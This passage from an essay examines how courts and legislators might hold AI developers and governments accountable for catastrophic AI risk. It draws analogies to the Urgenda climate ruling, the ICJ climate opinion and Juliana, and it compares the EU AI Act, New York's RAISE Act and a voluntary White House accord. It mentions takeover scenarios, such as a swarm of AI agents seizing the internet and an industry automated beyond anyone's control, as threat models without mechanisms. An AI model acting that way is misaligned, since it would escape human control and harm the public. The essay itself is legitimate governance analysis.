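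For irreversible harm, claims have to come earlier and ask the court to order conduct instead of money. Besides damages, Sindell wanted the companies to warn doctors and set up free clinics so that other women would discover their tumours in time. But she could point to women who were already ill. Somebody who sued an AI company to prevent the Production Web would have to persuade a judge that a harm nobody has yet suffered is likely enough to justify an order now.

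### A small share of the world's emissions

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, won a similar argument about climate change. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order that the Dutch state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges derived this duty from the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect people's lives and homes, and they enforced it without waiting for a disaster such as a flood.

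The state had argued that cutting Dutch emissions would make little difference because they were a very small part of the world's, but the court rejected this. As the case note *The “Strongest” Climate Ruling Yet* puts it, each country is responsible for its own share and can't escape that responsibility by comparing its share with the rest of the world's. If judges accepted the excuse from one country, almost any other could use it too, which is Thompson's objection to "someone else would have done it". The court also reasoned that countries are more likely to all do their part if none can use the excuse. *A New Classic in Climate Change Litigation* calls the judgment a landmark because it shows how a court can determine one state's duties when many others share responsibility for the harm.

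The International Court of Justice said in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state can break international law by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. If several states are responsible for the damage, an injured state can pursue one of them without pursuing the others. To get compensation, it would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that state's wrongful conduct and its own losses. The opinion is not binding, though national courts and governments may take notice of it.

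Climate change suits this reasoning because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming. A country with 1% of emissions causes very roughly 1% of the warming, and scientists can measure its emissions. AI risk has no comparable unit. Computing power is measurable, but a laboratory with 1% of the world's supply might cause all of a disaster or none of it. Like Glover's beans, the reasoning fits "Gradual Disempowerment" better, but even there, no one has agreed on how to measure each contribution.

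The Dutch judges could also rely on an existing target. Climate scientists had said that rich countries needed to cut their emissions by 25–40% by 2020, and governments, including the Dutch, had repeatedly endorsed that range. The court could leave the government to choose the measures, which helped answer the objection that judges were doing politicians' work. A judge who wanted to order slower AI development would have to set the target themselves.

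Location is another difficulty. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but most have no leading AI developer, so there is little their courts could order their governments to do directly about those developers. One exception is the Netherlands, which has no leading developer but controls exports of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

### The duties that bind now

Legislators have already imposed some duties on AI companies, so most do not have to wait for a judge to define their obligations. These duties are modest compared with the catastrophes in the stories.

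| Rule | Who must do what | Who can enforce it | What it does about competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU must document them. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the model from theft and report serious incidents | The European Commission, since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Puts the same duties on rivals that sell in the EU, but each answers for its own models |
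| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models must publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | The state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Puts the same duties on large rivals, without limiting their pace |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | Covers six important companies at once, but any of them can stop complying |

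A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe the Commission $1.5 billion in penalties, whereas New York's maximum for a repeated violation is about half an hour of that company's revenue. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall. Developers must register in New York from November 2026, as WXXI News reports in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, so the state will at least know whom to ask.

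NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would appoint someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. This looks like Thompson's proposal to name an overseer in advance, but an overseer who can't punish anyone depends on the companies' goodwill and is unlikely to have the independence Thompson wants.

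Common rules relieve some competitive pressure. If every large developer must spend two months testing for the same danger, a company doesn't fall behind by testing. Anthropic's old pledge lacked this advantage because it restrained only Anthropic. But companies remain free to compete on anything the rules don't cover. None of the three arrangements limits how quickly developers may improve their models, or holds a developer responsible for how its release affects the others' behaviour.

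In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means a large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The term can mislead here because a provider looks for this risk by examining its own model. That examination wouldn't reveal that ten companies with well-behaved models had together automated an industry beyond anyone's control.

According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, many rules for AI have this weakness because each company examines the component it makes or uses, while many harms come from how components, people and institutions interact. The essay compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina. The United States built a $14.5 billion flood control system for New Orleans, but broken levees were only one cause of the nearly 1,400 deaths. Run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed. In the Production Web,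 likewise, each company might file an accurate report on its management software while the web connecting the companies grew.

The same essay criticizes the AI Act for mostly relying on developers to evaluate their own models. It draws on research which found that companies lack independence and that their routines can filter out information about risk that a regulator needs. These are failures to meet Thompson's two requirements. The essay recommends that governments map everything that contributes to a given harm and bring in outside experts. It would have companies that use AI address only the risks of their particular uses, so somebody else would have to watch for systemic risks across the economy, and none of the three arrangements in the table assigns that job to anyone.

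### States that decline to regulate

If a government passes no law for its AI developers, the most direct claim on it comes from its own citizens. In countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, they could try to bring a case like *Urgenda*, though they would first have to convince a judge that the danger is real and that the state can do something about it. Americans would find this harder, because in *Juliana v. United States* (2020) a federal appeals court dismissed a climate case by young Americans on the grounds that the remedy they wanted had to come from elected politicians. Such claims are therefore weakest in the United States, where they would be most useful because most of the leading AI companies are American.

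Other states could rely on the International Court of Justice's reasoning about private companies. The duty to prevent serious harm to other countries is older than any climate treaty and isn't limited to pollution. It is a duty of *due diligence*, so a state must make a reasonable effort but need not guarantee success. Other states could therefore ask whether a government has assessed the risk, passed suitable rules and enforced them, without having to prove that it caused a particular harm. A government that had done none of this would have difficulty showing that it had made a reasonable effort.

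But neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so other countries usually couldn't force them to defend such a case. The UN General Assembly could ask for another advisory opinion, as it did on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The climate opinion came nearly 28 months after the request, whereas in September 2026 Amodei thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

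Claims on governments will therefore have to be mostly political, and a government can answer them with the same excuse as a company, that regulation would let its rivals win. As with companies, the excuse is stronger against a year's halt than against smaller measures. A country can require developers to report accidents and open their records to inspectors while losing little of its lead. It can also offer to limit its own companies if other countries limit theirs, which commits it to nothing unless they accept. Even when a halt would be too damaging, a government ought to be able to say what its inspectors found and how its rivals answered the offer, because if it never sent inspectors or made an offer, it doesn't know that its rivals left it no choice.
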